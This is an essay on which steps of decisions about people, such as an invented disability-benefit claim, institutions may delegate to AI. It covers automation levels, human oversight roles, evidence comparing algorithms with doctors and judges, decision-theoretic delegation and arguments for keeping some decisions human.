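# When parts of a human decision can be delegated to AI: epistemic and ethical conditions, and human oversight under the EU AI Act

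## What it means to delegate part of a decision

Public agencies, banks, hospitals and employers use software to help make decisions about individual people, such as who gets a loan, which applicants to interview, and which patient needs a follow-up scan. Often a program sorts the file, scores the applicant or proposes an outcome, and an official, doctor or manager does the rest. Delegation here means letting a machine settle a step of the decision that a person would otherwise settle. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about which steps an institution may delegate and what it owes the people affected when it does.

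Take an invented case. A warehouse worker with a damaged spine claims disability benefit from a public benefits office. No real agency or program stands behind the example, and real schemes differ in their details. The office has seven steps to get through:

1. sorting the forms, so that complete claims reach the right team;
2. summarising the medical evidence, say forty pages of letters and scan reports;
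3. scoring the claimant's capacity for work;
4. recommending an award or a refusal;
5. deciding;
6. giving the claimant reasons;
7. hearing an appeal, if he contests the result.

A program could do something at every one of these steps. Whether its output settles anything there is a separate matter.

### Tools, advice and delegation

A caseworker who types "surgery" into a search box and reads the results is using a tool, because she chose the question and works out what the answer means for the claim. If a program shows her the word "refuse" beside the claimant's name, she is getting advice, because the program answers the question she has to decide and she can accept or reject its answer. Delegation begins when the program's answer stands unless someone intervenes. If the capacity score goes straight into the file and everyone afterwards treats it as a fact about the claimant, the office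 has delegated step 3, even if nobody there calls it delegation.

Cortina Orts (2019), in *Ética de la inteligencia artificial*, a lecture to Spain's Royal Academy of Moral and Political Sciences, distinguished sharply between using intelligent systems while deciding and delegating significant decisions to them. Her example is a local election of April 2018 in Tama New Town, a district of Tokyo, where a robot candidate called Michihito Matsuda came third with 4,013 votes on a promise to end corruption. Tetsuzo Matsumoto, one of the men behind the candidacy, could have stood for office himself and consulted the machine once elected, which is very different from letting the machine govern.

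Her two-way split counts advice as use rather than delegation, which is right in principle but less reliable in practice. A caseworker with sixty claims a day and a recommendation beside each may stop opening the files. When automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output, takes hold, advice becomes delegation without anyone having chosen it. The rate of agreement alone is not enough to detect this. If the caseworker follows 97 per cent of the recommendations, she may have stopped checking, or the recommendations may simply be good.

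### Why a decision is a series of steps

*Decisional value scores* (Waters, Mapp and Honenberger, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of "decision": a situation in which someone has to take one of several paths, which the paper calls a choice point, and the path taken. A process as long as a benefit claim has many choice points. The paper quotes the economist Herbert Simon, for whom deciding was whatever process narrows many possible actions down to the one that someone carries out. On that description, much of the deciding is over before the caseworker signs, although people talk about "the decision" as if it happened at that moment. For example, a summary that leaves out the pain specialist's letter has already narrowed the caseworker's options, and so has a high score for capacity to work.

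Some of the narrowing happens before the claimant fills in a form. Waters and colleagues distinguish five stages in deciding with a machine-learning system, meaning a program that derives its rules from past examples. First, people select the type of model and the data. Second, people and software build and train the model. Third, the system processes a case internally, and fourth, it produces an output. Fifth, people apply the output, often with more software. Someone, quite possibly at an outside company, therefore chose the past claims used to train the capacity score. If those claims came mostly from office workers, the score may be less accurate for a warehouse worker, and the caseworker who applies it probably doesn't know this.

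Braun's (2019) definition in *Artificial Intelligence* describes institutions as delegating decisions, partly or completely, to automatically executed models through other people and companies. He compares this to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party acts for another and may not serve that party's interests. The usual remedy is to give the agent incentives to comply, which a benefits office can do with its supplier but hardly with software. Braun also treats delegating as a decision in itself, which institutions tend to take for granted because they assume the machine will do better. He wants them to spend less time on how to improve the system and more on when, why and how to delegate to it at all.

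One drawback of dividing a decision into steps is that no division is uniquely correct. Waters and colleagues expect different purposes to need different ways of counting. An office that wants to show that a human is in charge can draw its diagram so that a person always performs the step labelled "decision". The seven steps of the benefit claim were also chosen for convenience, since the summary could be split into choosing the documents and condensing them. Still, if the claim is treated as a single act, it can only be described as decided by a human or by a machine, and neither description is much use when software has done half the work.

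### Four functions and their degrees of automation

The best-known vocabulary for dividing up such work comes from engineering. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed that designers can automate four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, anywhere from not at all to fully, so a single level may not describe the whole system. In the benefits office, a program might fetch hospital records with no human help, do most of the analysis, suggest an outcome, and leave the payment to a clerk.

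The model is also meant to guide the choice of levels. Its primary test is how an arrangement affects the performance of the people working with it, since automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it, and can add new coordination tasks. The secondary tests are reliability and the adverse consequences of decisions and actions. This ranking makes sense for designers concerned with the system's operator, but it fits a benefit claim less well, because the claimant has the most to lose and never uses the system.

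The model's third function, selection, also fits decisions about people poorly. It covers both suggesting a refusal and issuing one, though at different levels, and the two are very different for the claimant. It is clearer to distinguish five things a machine can do in a decision: collect, analyse, recommend, choose and act. Steps 6 and 7 of the claim fit none of these neatly. An engineer's account can end once the valve has closed, but a claimant who loses will want to know why and may want somebody to review the decision.

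Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, still argue over how useful the model is. Kaber questioned both the evidence for it and its value to designers. In a reply, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with much of this. They accept that models built on how humans process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems, in which case their predictions would not match observations. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the model he helped to write, and holds that simplifying some parts and elaborating others can meet some of Kaber's concerns. *To automate or not to automate* rejects the middle of the continuum. Its "cliff-edge" principle gives each task either to a person or to automation, on the ground that anything in between harms performance.

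These objections concern whether a designer can derive a good system from the model. They are much weaker against using the model to describe who does what. The cliff-edge principle presupposes a division into tasks, so it is compatible with delegating some steps of the claim and keeping others. If the principle is right, it counts against a popular compromise in which the program recommends and the caseworker approves.

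### Function, context, level of intervention and impact

Whether the office may delegate a step depends on the machine's function, the context, the level of intervention and the impact on the people affected. The context includes the field, the institution and the conditions in which it makes the decision. The level of intervention is how far the output determines the outcome and how much a person can still change. The impact includes how serious the effects are and whether anyone can reverse them. It is easy to mistake any one of these four factors for a sufficient test.

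The function a system performs, such as sorting or deciding, is a poor guide to how serious the delegation is. A program that sorts forms can end a claim by filing it under "incomplete" before anybody reads it, while a program that decides on its own when to send acknowledgement letters is no cause for concern. Cortina Orts retells a case from a book by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, in which Washington, D.C. rated its schoolteachers with a tool called IMPACT. Pupils' scores in mathematics and reading made up half of a teacher's overall rating, and the city dismissed teachers who fell below a set level. Sarah Wysocki lost her job this way, although her principal, parents and pupils all valued her highly, and the consultancy behind the algorithm could not explain her score to her. The algorithm's function was analysis, but its output largely determined her dismissal.

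Context alone is not enough either. Health care includes both booking rooms and reading mammograms, so a single rule for machines "in medicine" would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. The same level of intervention can also be acceptable in one case and not in another. An emergency brake on a self-driving car is useful because it acts too fast for anyone to step in, but a program that stopped disability payments with equally little chance to intervene would be hard to defend. Impact depends on the outcome, whichever step is automated. Refusing the warehouse worker is equally serious whether the office uses a program to fetch his address or to score his capacity for work, so impact alone gives no basis for treating those programs differently. A workable rule has to combine all four factors, and the EU's AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, does so in its own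 way.

### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers speak loosely of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) observe that "in the loop" can refer to someone who labels training examples or to a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. They propose to define the two terms causally instead of spatially. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution, which makes her involvement constitutive. A person is on the loop if the process produces its decision by default without her, but she can prevent, modify or override it, which makes her involvement corrective.

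A quick way to tell a gate from a switch is to imagine that the caseworker calls in sick. She was a gate if the claims pile up until she returns, and at most a switch if the letters go out anyway.

A sliding scale makes this easy to miss. At level 5 on the scale that Parasuraman and colleagues used, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. If the person does nothing, the refusal letter is therefore held back at level 5 but sent at level 6. Although the two levels are adjacent, Baum and Laux argue that the person's role differs in kind between them.

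Corrective involvement also varies with its timing. A reviewer, the person the office assigns to check the machine's output or oversee its operation, may be able to stop a refusal before it takes effect. Baum and Laux call this synchronous. It is still synchronous if the letters wait overnight in a batch, because the term depends on whether she can still change the decision. A monthly audit of past refusals is asynchronous, since it can improve the system for later claimants but comes too late for this one. In the anticipatory form, people set limits in advance, for instance that the program may award benefit but never refuse it, and revise those limits as they see how the program behaves, without watching individual cases.

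Neither a gate nor a switch guarantees that the person involved thinks about the decision. A caseworker who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day may contribute nothing to the decisions, even though each one requires that approval. Experiments by Green and Chen, which Baum and Laux cite, found that showing people an algorithmic risk score changed their decisions, in some cases for the worse. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the term "human oversight" for a corrective role in which the overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor the process and able to intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. An attentive person with a switch may protect the claimant better than an inattentive person at a gate.

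One person often holds both roles. The caseworker who must sign at step 5 is also the only one who can notice that the software has gone wrong, and Baum and Laux warn that running a process weakens the distance a person needs to oversee it. They suggest adding an independent overseer who looks at patterns across many cases, or building the system to show where her judgement disagrees with independent benchmarks.

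Delegation also differs in whether the person could have reached her judgement without the machine. Baum and Laux call an arrangement complementary if she could have, as when a judge weighs a risk score against her own reading of the case, and hybrid if she could not, as when a surgeon sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay. They allow for degrees between the two. The caseworker's arrangement is complementary in principle, because she could read the forty pages herself. But on a busy day she reads the program's summary instead and uses it to check the program's recommendation, so her check has little independence from the program. Delegating step 2 has weakened the check at step 5, so an office that approves each delegation separately can end up with less human control than it thinks it has.

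There are four competing positions on which parts of a decision to delegate to AI. The first is that institutions should delegate a step wherever the machine decides it better than people do. The second is that some decisions should be reserved for people however well the machine performs, so that someone can always give reasons for the decision and take responsibility for it. The third is that people and machines should share decisions, provided that a person who understands the running system can intervene and stop it. The fourth is that the institution must justify each delegation beforehand to the people affected.

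## The case for delegating wherever the machine decides better

Supporters of delegating wherever the machine decides better argue that an institution with power over people owes them the best decision it can make. If the benefits office wrongly refuses the claimant with the damaged spine, he may lose his home, and it is little comfort that a human made the mistake. Caseworkers misread files, tire towards the end of a shift and treat some kinds of claimant worse than others without noticing. On this view, if a program makes fewer and less serious mistakes, an office that still leaves the decision to a caseworker is subjecting claimants to avoidable errors.

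Some of the unfairness comes from who happens to decide. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* reports work by Ash and Chen on 26 American appellate judges who later served on the Supreme Court. Moving from the most Democratic to the most Republican pattern of citing precedents was associated with a 32-point rise in the chance of a conservative vote. Decisions in a benefits office are probably less erratic, because appeal courts get the hard cases, where the law leaves the most room for judgment. But a claimant whose result depends on which official handles his file still has a real complaint, and a fixed formula removes it by giving the same answer to the same facts.

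The argument for delegating a decision requires the machine to be better than the people who would otherwise decide, but not necessarily good, so a list of machine errors doesn't refute it. Applying the argument requires measuring how well both the machine and the people decide, which psychologists began doing long before anyone used the term "machine learning".

### From Meehl's formulas to the bail courts

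In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of predicting what will happen to a person. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the clinical method as thinking informally about the data, perhaps discussing the case with colleagues, and the mechanical method as using a fixed procedure, such as an equation, to turn the data into a prediction. Across 136 studies on a wide range of subjects, Grove and Meehl found the mechanical method almost always equal or superior.

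Many of the "equal or superior" results were ties. According to lecture notes from the University of Minnesota, 63 of the studies favoured the mechanical method, 65 found similar performance and 8 favoured the clinician. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, put the average advantage at about 10 per cent. A supporter of delegation can accept the ties because a formula is usually cheaper and more consistent, but an opponent can answer that accuracy gave no reason to remove the person in those 65 studies.

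The lecture notes also report that the formula's lead over clinicians was larger in studies that included interviews (an effect size, or standardised gap, of 0.2, against 0.07 in those that did not), and that clinicians' training and experience made no measurable difference to it. These two findings are more awkward for the opponent, who might naturally expect an experienced officer who meets the claimant to notice what a formula misses.

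These studies compared ways of combining data that someone had already collected, so they are relevant to step 3 of the benefit claim, scoring the claimant's capacity for work, and perhaps to step 4, recommending an outcome. They are much weaker evidence for letting a program decide which of the forty pages matter, or for dropping the conversation in which the claimant explains that he can lift a box once but not all day.

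Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends heavily on predicting what the defendant would do if released. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) cites a study of bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues as evidence that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the more or less random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient and strict judges therefore saw similar defendants, and the behavior of those whom only the lenient judges released gave some indication of how the strict judges' detainees would have behaved.

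In one simulation, following the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. Racial disparities could fall at the same time. This is among the strongest evidence for delegation, because both defendants and the public benefited. But the gains were simulated, and a real court would also have to get its judges to follow the algorithm.

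The result also does not carry over to every risk score a court might buy. *Psychological AI* discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 undisclosed variables that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants. COMPAS predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. The research tradition from Meehl to Kleinberg supports only particular procedures that have been tested against people, not the general claim that machines decide better.

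### Language models against doctors and judges

The older formulas needed their data arranged in columns. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer in text, can read the letters themselves. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's model o1 on the records of 76 randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and two attending physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three moments: on arrival, when a doctor first saw the patient, and on admission to a ward. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told their source, and could hardly ever tell whether a list came from the model or a physician.

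o1's lead over the two physicians was largest when patients arrived and the least information was available. It gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67.1 per cent of cases, against 55.3 and 50.0 per cent for the physicians. By admission, when all three had more information, the scores were 81.6, 78.9 and 69.7 per cent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Two physicians are a small sample, and the raters gave identical quality scores only 54 per cent of the time. The test also used only text, whereas a doctor can see that a patient is grey and sweating. Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency test a proof of concept and ask for trials in live care, partly because emergency doctors spend much of their effort deciding who needs treatment first and where to send patients, which is different from diagnosing them. The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance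 of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the version in *Science* dropped the word "superhuman" from the title. However, newer models had replaced o1 by the time the paper came out, so the result may understate what current systems can do.

For the benefits office, this is good evidence about reading medical records and forming an assessment from them, which is most of steps 2 and 3. It is only indirect evidence about deciding who should get which benefits.

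Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. The versions differed in how sympathetic the defendant appeared and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy did not, whereas sympathy swayed the human judges at the margins. In an April 2026 lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described another experiment, in which models and judges decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while the judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

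Posner doesn't conclude that the models are better judges. He points out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and few people would want students on the bench. Measuring accuracy can't settle whether sympathy is an error or part of good judging, because that is a dispute about the standard. Doctors mostly avoid this problem because they can agree afterwards on what the patient had. Benefits decisions fall somewhere in between. The rules define inability to work, but two honest assessors can disagree about whether a man who can sit for forty minutes meets the definition.

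### What the office must know before it delegates

If a supplier tells the office that its capacity score is right 94 per cent of the time, the office still needs to know much more before relying on the score.

Anyone deciding whether to delegate a claim to a program needs to know its accuracy on similar claims. A program that errs on 60 claims in 1,000 might make 20 of those errors on just 100 claims from manual workers. It would then be right for 80 per cent of them and about 96 per cent of everyone else, so the overall figure of 94 per cent would overstate its accuracy for a warehouse worker. The condition of the files also matters. Brodeur and colleagues warn that test cases which clinicians have tidied up may overstate how well a model handles the messy records of ordinary practice.

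The program's probabilities should also be calibrated. Of the claimants it gives an 80 per cent chance of qualifying, for example, about 80 per cent should qualify. A program can classify most claimants correctly and still give them badly wrong probabilities, which is a serious fault if the office uses those probabilities to choose which claims a person should review.

The program also fails on some kinds of claims, which might include those involving rare diseases, handwritten letters, or two moderate complaints that are disabling in combination. The office should know these kinds in advance and route such claims elsewhere. In some fields, the program may fail across the whole subject. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* cautions that algorithms do not necessarily beat people in deeply uncertain settings, and there the people who forecast well were also better at telling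 when the model would help.

The hardest requirement is a ground truth, an independent record of the right answers. If the supplier trained and tested the score on the officers' past decisions, "94 per cent accurate" means only that it agrees with the officers 94 per cent of the time. It would reproduce their mistakes, and no such test could show it to be better than they are. Later events are an imperfect check because they don't show what would have happened under a different decision. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* describes this problem in lending and bail, where nobody learns whether the rejected applicant would have repaid the loan, and suggests that it may push decision-makers towards harshness. In the benefits office, a man who was wrongly refused may take a job anyway because he needs the money, and his payslips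 then look like proof that the refusal was right. Probably the best available substitute is a panel of assessors who decide a random sample of claims afresh, without seeing the score or the original outcome. That is slow and expensive, and the assessors will not always agree.

Finally, the office needs a warning when conditions change. If a hospital adopts a new letter template or parliament rewrites the test for incapacity, last year's record is out of date. Appeals take months to accumulate, so the office can watch for sudden shifts in the incoming files and the refusal rate, and keep sending a few randomly chosen claims to the panel.

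An office that meets all of these conditions knows how often the program is right, but it still has to decide whether that is good enough.

### Accuracy, alignment and reach

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (December 2025) give a formal account of when a principal should delegate a decision to an agent rather than make it herself. They weigh three properties of the agent: accuracy (how well its beliefs fit the facts), value alignment (how closely its aims match the principal's), and reach (the range of problems and options open to it, which may be wider than hers).

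The conditions for trusting the agent with every possible decision are extremely demanding. Even if the two share all their values, whenever the principal learns that the agent expects something to be worth at least a certain amount, she must come to expect that too. If their values may differ, they must also be almost perfectly aligned. But almost nobody delegates on those terms. For example, people who resent a financial adviser's fees still hire one because the adviser knows more. Herrmann and colleagues show that delegating a particular kind of decision can be rational despite quite serious misalignment.

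Their rule for that case uses simple gambles. Each gamble pays some amount, positive or negative, to anyone who accepts it, and declining pays nothing. The loss, L, is the average size of the mistakes, counting both losing gambles accepted and winning gambles declined. The gain, G, is the average size of the winning gambles accepted. The score is S = L − G, and a lower score is better. The principal should delegate if

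S (agent, on the problems the agent would face) ≤ S (principal, on the problems she would face).

One example isolates the effect of reach. Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, but Alice can reach three boxes, while Bob can reach those three and two more. Every number in a box is equally likely to be the payout, so Alice and Bob each open a box they can reach unless the average of its numbers is negative.

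| Box | Possible payouts | Open it? | Loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | Yes | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | Yes | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | No | 1.67 | 0 |
| 4 (Bob only) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Yes | 0 | 2.50 |
| 5 (Bob only) | 5, 5, 5 | Yes | 0 | 5.00 |

Opening box 1 loses 6 one time in three, an average loss of 2, and otherwise wins 3 or 9, an average gain of 4. Across her three boxes, Alice's average loss is 2.56 and her average gain is 2.67, so her score, loss minus gain, is −0.11. Across all five boxes, Bob's average loss is 1.53 and his average gain is 3.10, so his score is −1.57. Lower scores are better, so Alice should delegate to Bob even though he is no cleverer than she is.

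In another example, misalignment cancels out an advantage in knowledge. A box contains −5, 3 or 8, and Alice always opens it because the average is 2. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before deciding, but his own payoff is either 4 more or 3 less than hers, which tempts him to open bad boxes or leave good ones shut. Over the twelve equally likely combinations, Alice earns 24 by deciding herself and 23 by letting Bob decide, because his four mistakes lose slightly more than her four.

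Reach is the most useful addition here because comparisons of accuracy leave it out. A program could reread every refusal of the past five years for mistakes, which no caseworker has time to do. It could just as easily search every claimant's social media for signs of fitness. In both cases the office would be making a new kind of decision as well as making an old one faster.

The theory assumes that both parties have consistent beliefs and aims and maximise expected value. Herrmann and colleagues concede that this rarely holds in practice, least of all for neural networks, and treat the result as a benchmark. A bigger difficulty is that in decisions about other people the principal is the office, so the claimant's interests count only as far as the office cares about them. If the office mainly wants to save money, a program that refuses too many people is perfectly aligned with it, and the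 rule will favour delegation.

The score also weights some mistakes more heavily than others. Declining a winning gamble both raises L and lowers G, so it counts twice as much as accepting a losing gamble of the same size. Anyone who applied the formula to grants and refusals would therefore be assuming that some mistakes are worse than others.

### When one kind of mistake is worse

Counting errors also involves a view, namely that all errors are equally bad. Suppose the office tests the program and its officers on the same 1,000 claims, with these invented results:

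| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | Total errors | Cost if a refusal counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 50 | 10 | 60 | 260 |
| Officers | 20 | 70 | 90 | 170 |

The machine makes a third fewer errors, but a wrongful refusal can leave a disabled man with no money, which is worse than the loss to the public from a wrongful grant. If the office counts one wrongful refusal as five wrongful grants, the machine's 50 wrongful refusals and 10 wrongful grants score 5 × 50 + 10 = 260. The officers' 20 wrongful refusals and 70 wrongful grants score 5 × 20 + 70 = 170, so the machine does worse despite being more accurate.

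The two are level, at 110 each, when a wrongful refusal counts twice as much as a wrongful grant, and the officers do better at any higher weight, not only at five. So the office can choose between them without setting an exact weight, as long as it knows whether a wrongful refusal is more than twice as bad as a wrongful grant. Most people would probably say it is.

A supporter of delegation has a good reply: this argument counts against only one setting of the program. If the program produces probabilities, the office can change the cut-off for refusal. Let p be the probability that the claimant qualifies. Refusing the claim has an expected harm of 5p, and granting it has an expected harm of 1 − p, so refusal is the better choice only when p is below one in six. A program that refuses people with a 40 per cent chance of qualifying is using the wrong cut-off for an office with these values.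 Lowering the cut-off would turn some of the 50 wrongful refusals into correct grants, but it would also produce more wrongful grants. The office would have to run the test again to find out whether the program then beats the officers on both counts.

However, this reply depends on the program's probabilities being well calibrated. If claimants to whom the program gives a 10 per cent chance of qualifying actually qualify 30 per cent of the time, the average loss is 1.5 from refusing one of them and 0.7 from granting the claim. The office would make the worse choice each time it refused one, while believing that it had been generous.

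It also depends on being able to see the mistakes. Suppose the office discovers every wrongful grant through its fraud checks, but learns of a wrongful refusal only when the claimant appeals and wins, which happens one time in five. The office will then record 10 wrongful refusals by the machine and 4 by the officers. Even if a wrongful refusal counts five times as much as a wrongful grant, the weighted total of recorded mistakes is 60 for the machine and 90 for the officers. The office could apply the right weights to its records in good faith and still choose the decider that does more harm.

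Somebody also has to decide how much weight each kind of mistake gets, and a supplier can do it without anyone noticing. Albright, a researcher quoted by the Minneapolis Fed, separates an algorithm's prediction from its recommendation. A recommendation adds a rule for turning the prediction into an action, and that rule contains a judgement about which mistakes matter more. If the office buys a program that displays "refuse", it gets the supplier's judgement about mistakes as well as the prediction.

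### Whether a good record is reason enough

Suppose the program performs well on claims from manual workers, its probabilities are sound and the cut-off reflects the office's values, but nobody can explain how it gets from the file to the score. May the caseworker rely on it?

Reliabilists think the caseworker may rely on a system she can't explain. They hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. The philosopher Juan Durán and the ethicist Karin Jongsma defend trust in opaque medical AI on similar grounds, and the philosopher Alex John London also puts a tested record ahead of an explanation. This fits everyday practice, since the caseworker already relies on blood tests whose chemistry she couldn't describe. Caputo makes a similar point about government. Legislatures hand technical questions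 to expert agencies whose work they do not fully understand, and relying on someone else's competence is not always a bad idea.

Babushkina argues against this view in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*. She holds that anyone who bases a decision on a machine's output has a duty to work out first whether that output is a good reason to believe what it seems to indicate. In her example, a person is deciding whether to adopt an animal they can't see, and a program with a high success rate reports that it is probably a dog. Unknown to the person, the program recognises wolves by the snow in the background, because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. If the animal does turn out to be a dog, the person was right by luck and didn't know it was one. Babushkina concludes that people should never use AI in a decision without some further way of checking whether its output is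 true.

The capacity score could easily depend on a misleading cue, like the snow in the earlier example. The program may have learned to associate letters from a certain clinic with fitness for work because that clinic mostly treats office staff with sore necks. If the warehouse worker went there too, his score would rise.

A reliabilist can fairly say that such a program was never reliable. It worked on one kind of file, and the supplier advertised its accuracy as if it held for all of them. This is why accuracy on similar cases has to come first among the conditions. But the office still needs to know which cases are similar. Testers can check manual workers separately because they thought of that group, but they are unlikely to check for clinics unless they have some idea of what the program is responding to. Looking inside the program is therefore useful even to a reliabilist, because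 it helps to find out where the program stops being accurate.

Babushkina's standard seems too strict in another respect. She objects that an AI system can't guarantee a true answer about a new case, but a doctor can't either. The physicians in Boston had the exact or a very close diagnosis on arrival in about half the cases, and nobody thinks that patients should have ignored them. Human reasons can be opaque too. Posner stressed that judges' public justifications differ from how they reach their decisions, and Caputo notes that algorithms are often easier to explain and correct than people, once somebody has found the fault.

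Asking the program to write out its reasons helps less than it appears to. Language models produce plausible legal arguments, but as Posner put it, "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". Caputo hopes that duties to give reasons and to consider the whole record can make up for a reviewer's lack of expertise, as they do when courts review expert agencies. But those duties require an agency to give its true reasons, and nobody can yet be sure that a model does so. The written reasons still have some use as claims about the file. If the program writes that the claimant can lift twenty kilos and his specialist wrote five, the caseworker can see the mistake without knowing how the program works.

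The two sides disagree most about this kind of conflict. Suppose that the program is right on 94 of every 100 claims like this one, and that the specialist's letter suggests this may be one of the other six. The caseworker can't tell whether the program has already taken the letter into account, so she can't decide what to do from its record alone. Critics will say that this is why she must be able to evaluate the reasons. Reliabilists will say that people see exceptions too readily, and they have some evidence. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The office can check which side is right about its own staff by collecting the claims in which a caseworker thought she had found an exception, having the panel decide them afresh, and counting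 how often she was right.

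## The case for reserving some decisions to people

Suppose the office makes that count and finds that the program does better than its caseworkers even on the claims they thought were exceptions. A supporter of delegation would then let the program decide. Others think the count doesn't settle the matter, because a man who loses his income may have complaints that a correct decision doesn't answer. They offer four arguments, and a reader can accept any one and reject the rest.

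### Respect for the person facing the decision

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that handing grave decisions to AI can degrade people even if the AI always reaches the conclusion that human experts would have reached. She builds on an idea that the philosopher Stephen Darwall set out in 1977. Recognition respect is the respect that people can claim simply because they are human moral agents, however well or badly they have behaved. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

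1. People with authority over others owe them recognition respect.
2. In a grave decision, this takes someone who appreciates what is at stake for this particular person and endorses the decision as her own. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
3. An AI system can't do it, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and shares none of the vulnerability of a human life.
4. So in at least some grave cases a person should decide, even if the AI would have decided correctly.

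Susienka's main examples are judges and doctors, who already have duties to the particular people in front of them. Her argument applies less obviously to a caseworker who never meets the claimant. But she also includes the duties citizens have to one another, and expects the decisions reserved for people to be those about liberty, health and relationships, so a decision on a disability claim probably qualifies.

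She thinks the people who hand over the decision lose something too. A caseworker who has to refuse a man she believes deserves help may start to ask whether the rule is good. A caseworker who only passes on a result has less reason to ask, and citizens in general may come to feel they have no responsibility for how their society treats people.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that people show more respect than machines do. In a system that handles claims in bulk, claimants may have to expose their failings to a powerful stranger who ranks them in a hurry and may dislike them. They might find an impersonal program less humiliating. The law professor Cary Coglianese agrees in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, and points to eBay's fully automated tool for settling disputes. Customers who have used it are more inclined to return to eBay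 than customers who never had a dispute. An eBay dispute is very different from a disability claim, but the example shows that people don't always want a human to hear them.

The objection is serious for the benefits office. A caseworker with sixty claims a day has about eight minutes for each, and nobody can bear much moral weight in that time. Susienka's defenders can answer that an inattentive caseworker is failing in her duty, so the claimant can complain and the office can correct her, whereas nobody expects a program to care about the claimant. I think this answer works, but it changes the conclusion. The claimant is entitled to an attentive person, and an office that reserves decisions to people without giving them time to pay attention does not meet that requirement.

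Susienka also objects that a claimant deserves a judgement about his own case but gets "a report about people like me" from a program. This objection is less convincing, because an experienced caseworker also relies on what she has seen of similar people and, as Huq points out, a designer can give a program information about the individual. Whether a decision considers the claimant's own circumstances is therefore a separate question from whether a person makes it.

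Huq argues against the respect argument but admits he may have no complete response to the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, who holds that the law's moral claim on citizens depends on letting them take part as equals. Huq simply doesn't find this view compelling, and measuring accuracy could not settle the disagreement.

### Facts and what we owe people

Instead of starting from the claimant's standing, DeVita, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, starts from what a decision of this kind consists of:

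1. A high-stakes decision has a factual dimension, such as a diagnosis, and a moral dimension, which concerns how to treat people and what we owe them.
2. The decider has to weigh the facts in the light of the moral concerns, and the moral concerns in the light of the facts.
3. This takes moral knowledge that people acquire by living among other people.
4. AI systems have no such experience and so lack the knowledge.
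5. So they can't properly make high-stakes decisions, and people should be very cautious about relying on them.

DeVita imagines an emergency room after a motorway pile-up, with more casualties than the staff can treat. A doctor has to weigh injuries, ages and chances of survival, and revise her view as new patients arrive. Sometimes no order of treatment is the right one. DeVita doubts that anyone could reduce what the doctor is doing to text, numbers or data structures. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) likewise hold that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations, which still matter even if human decision-makers are flawed.

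The capacity score in the benefits office mixes the two dimensions. It is a fact that the claimant can sit for forty minutes, but whether it is reasonable to expect him to do so every day, in that much pain, depends partly on what the public owes him.

One answer is that a program with no moral experience of its own could learn the moral part of a decision from people. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, whose proposal DeVita discusses, would survey people about which features of a situation matter. In allocating a kidney, for example, age and time on the waiting list matter, but race doesn't. Designers would then correct the answers for bias, add some ethical rules and train the program on the result.

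DeVita has several replies. The moral judgements people give in a survey may be wrong. People disagree about how much weight to give overall health against time on the list, even when they agree both matter. They also choose differently when they know their choices will train an AI. And good moral judgement sometimes departs from every earlier pattern because the situation is new.

The reply about disagreement proves less than DeVita needs, since caseworkers disagree about weights too. Somebody has to choose the weights, and a survey can't do that alone, but that doesn't mean a person must apply them every time. The reply about new situations is stronger, since there is no particular reason to expect a program trained on ordinary claims to get an unprecedented one right.

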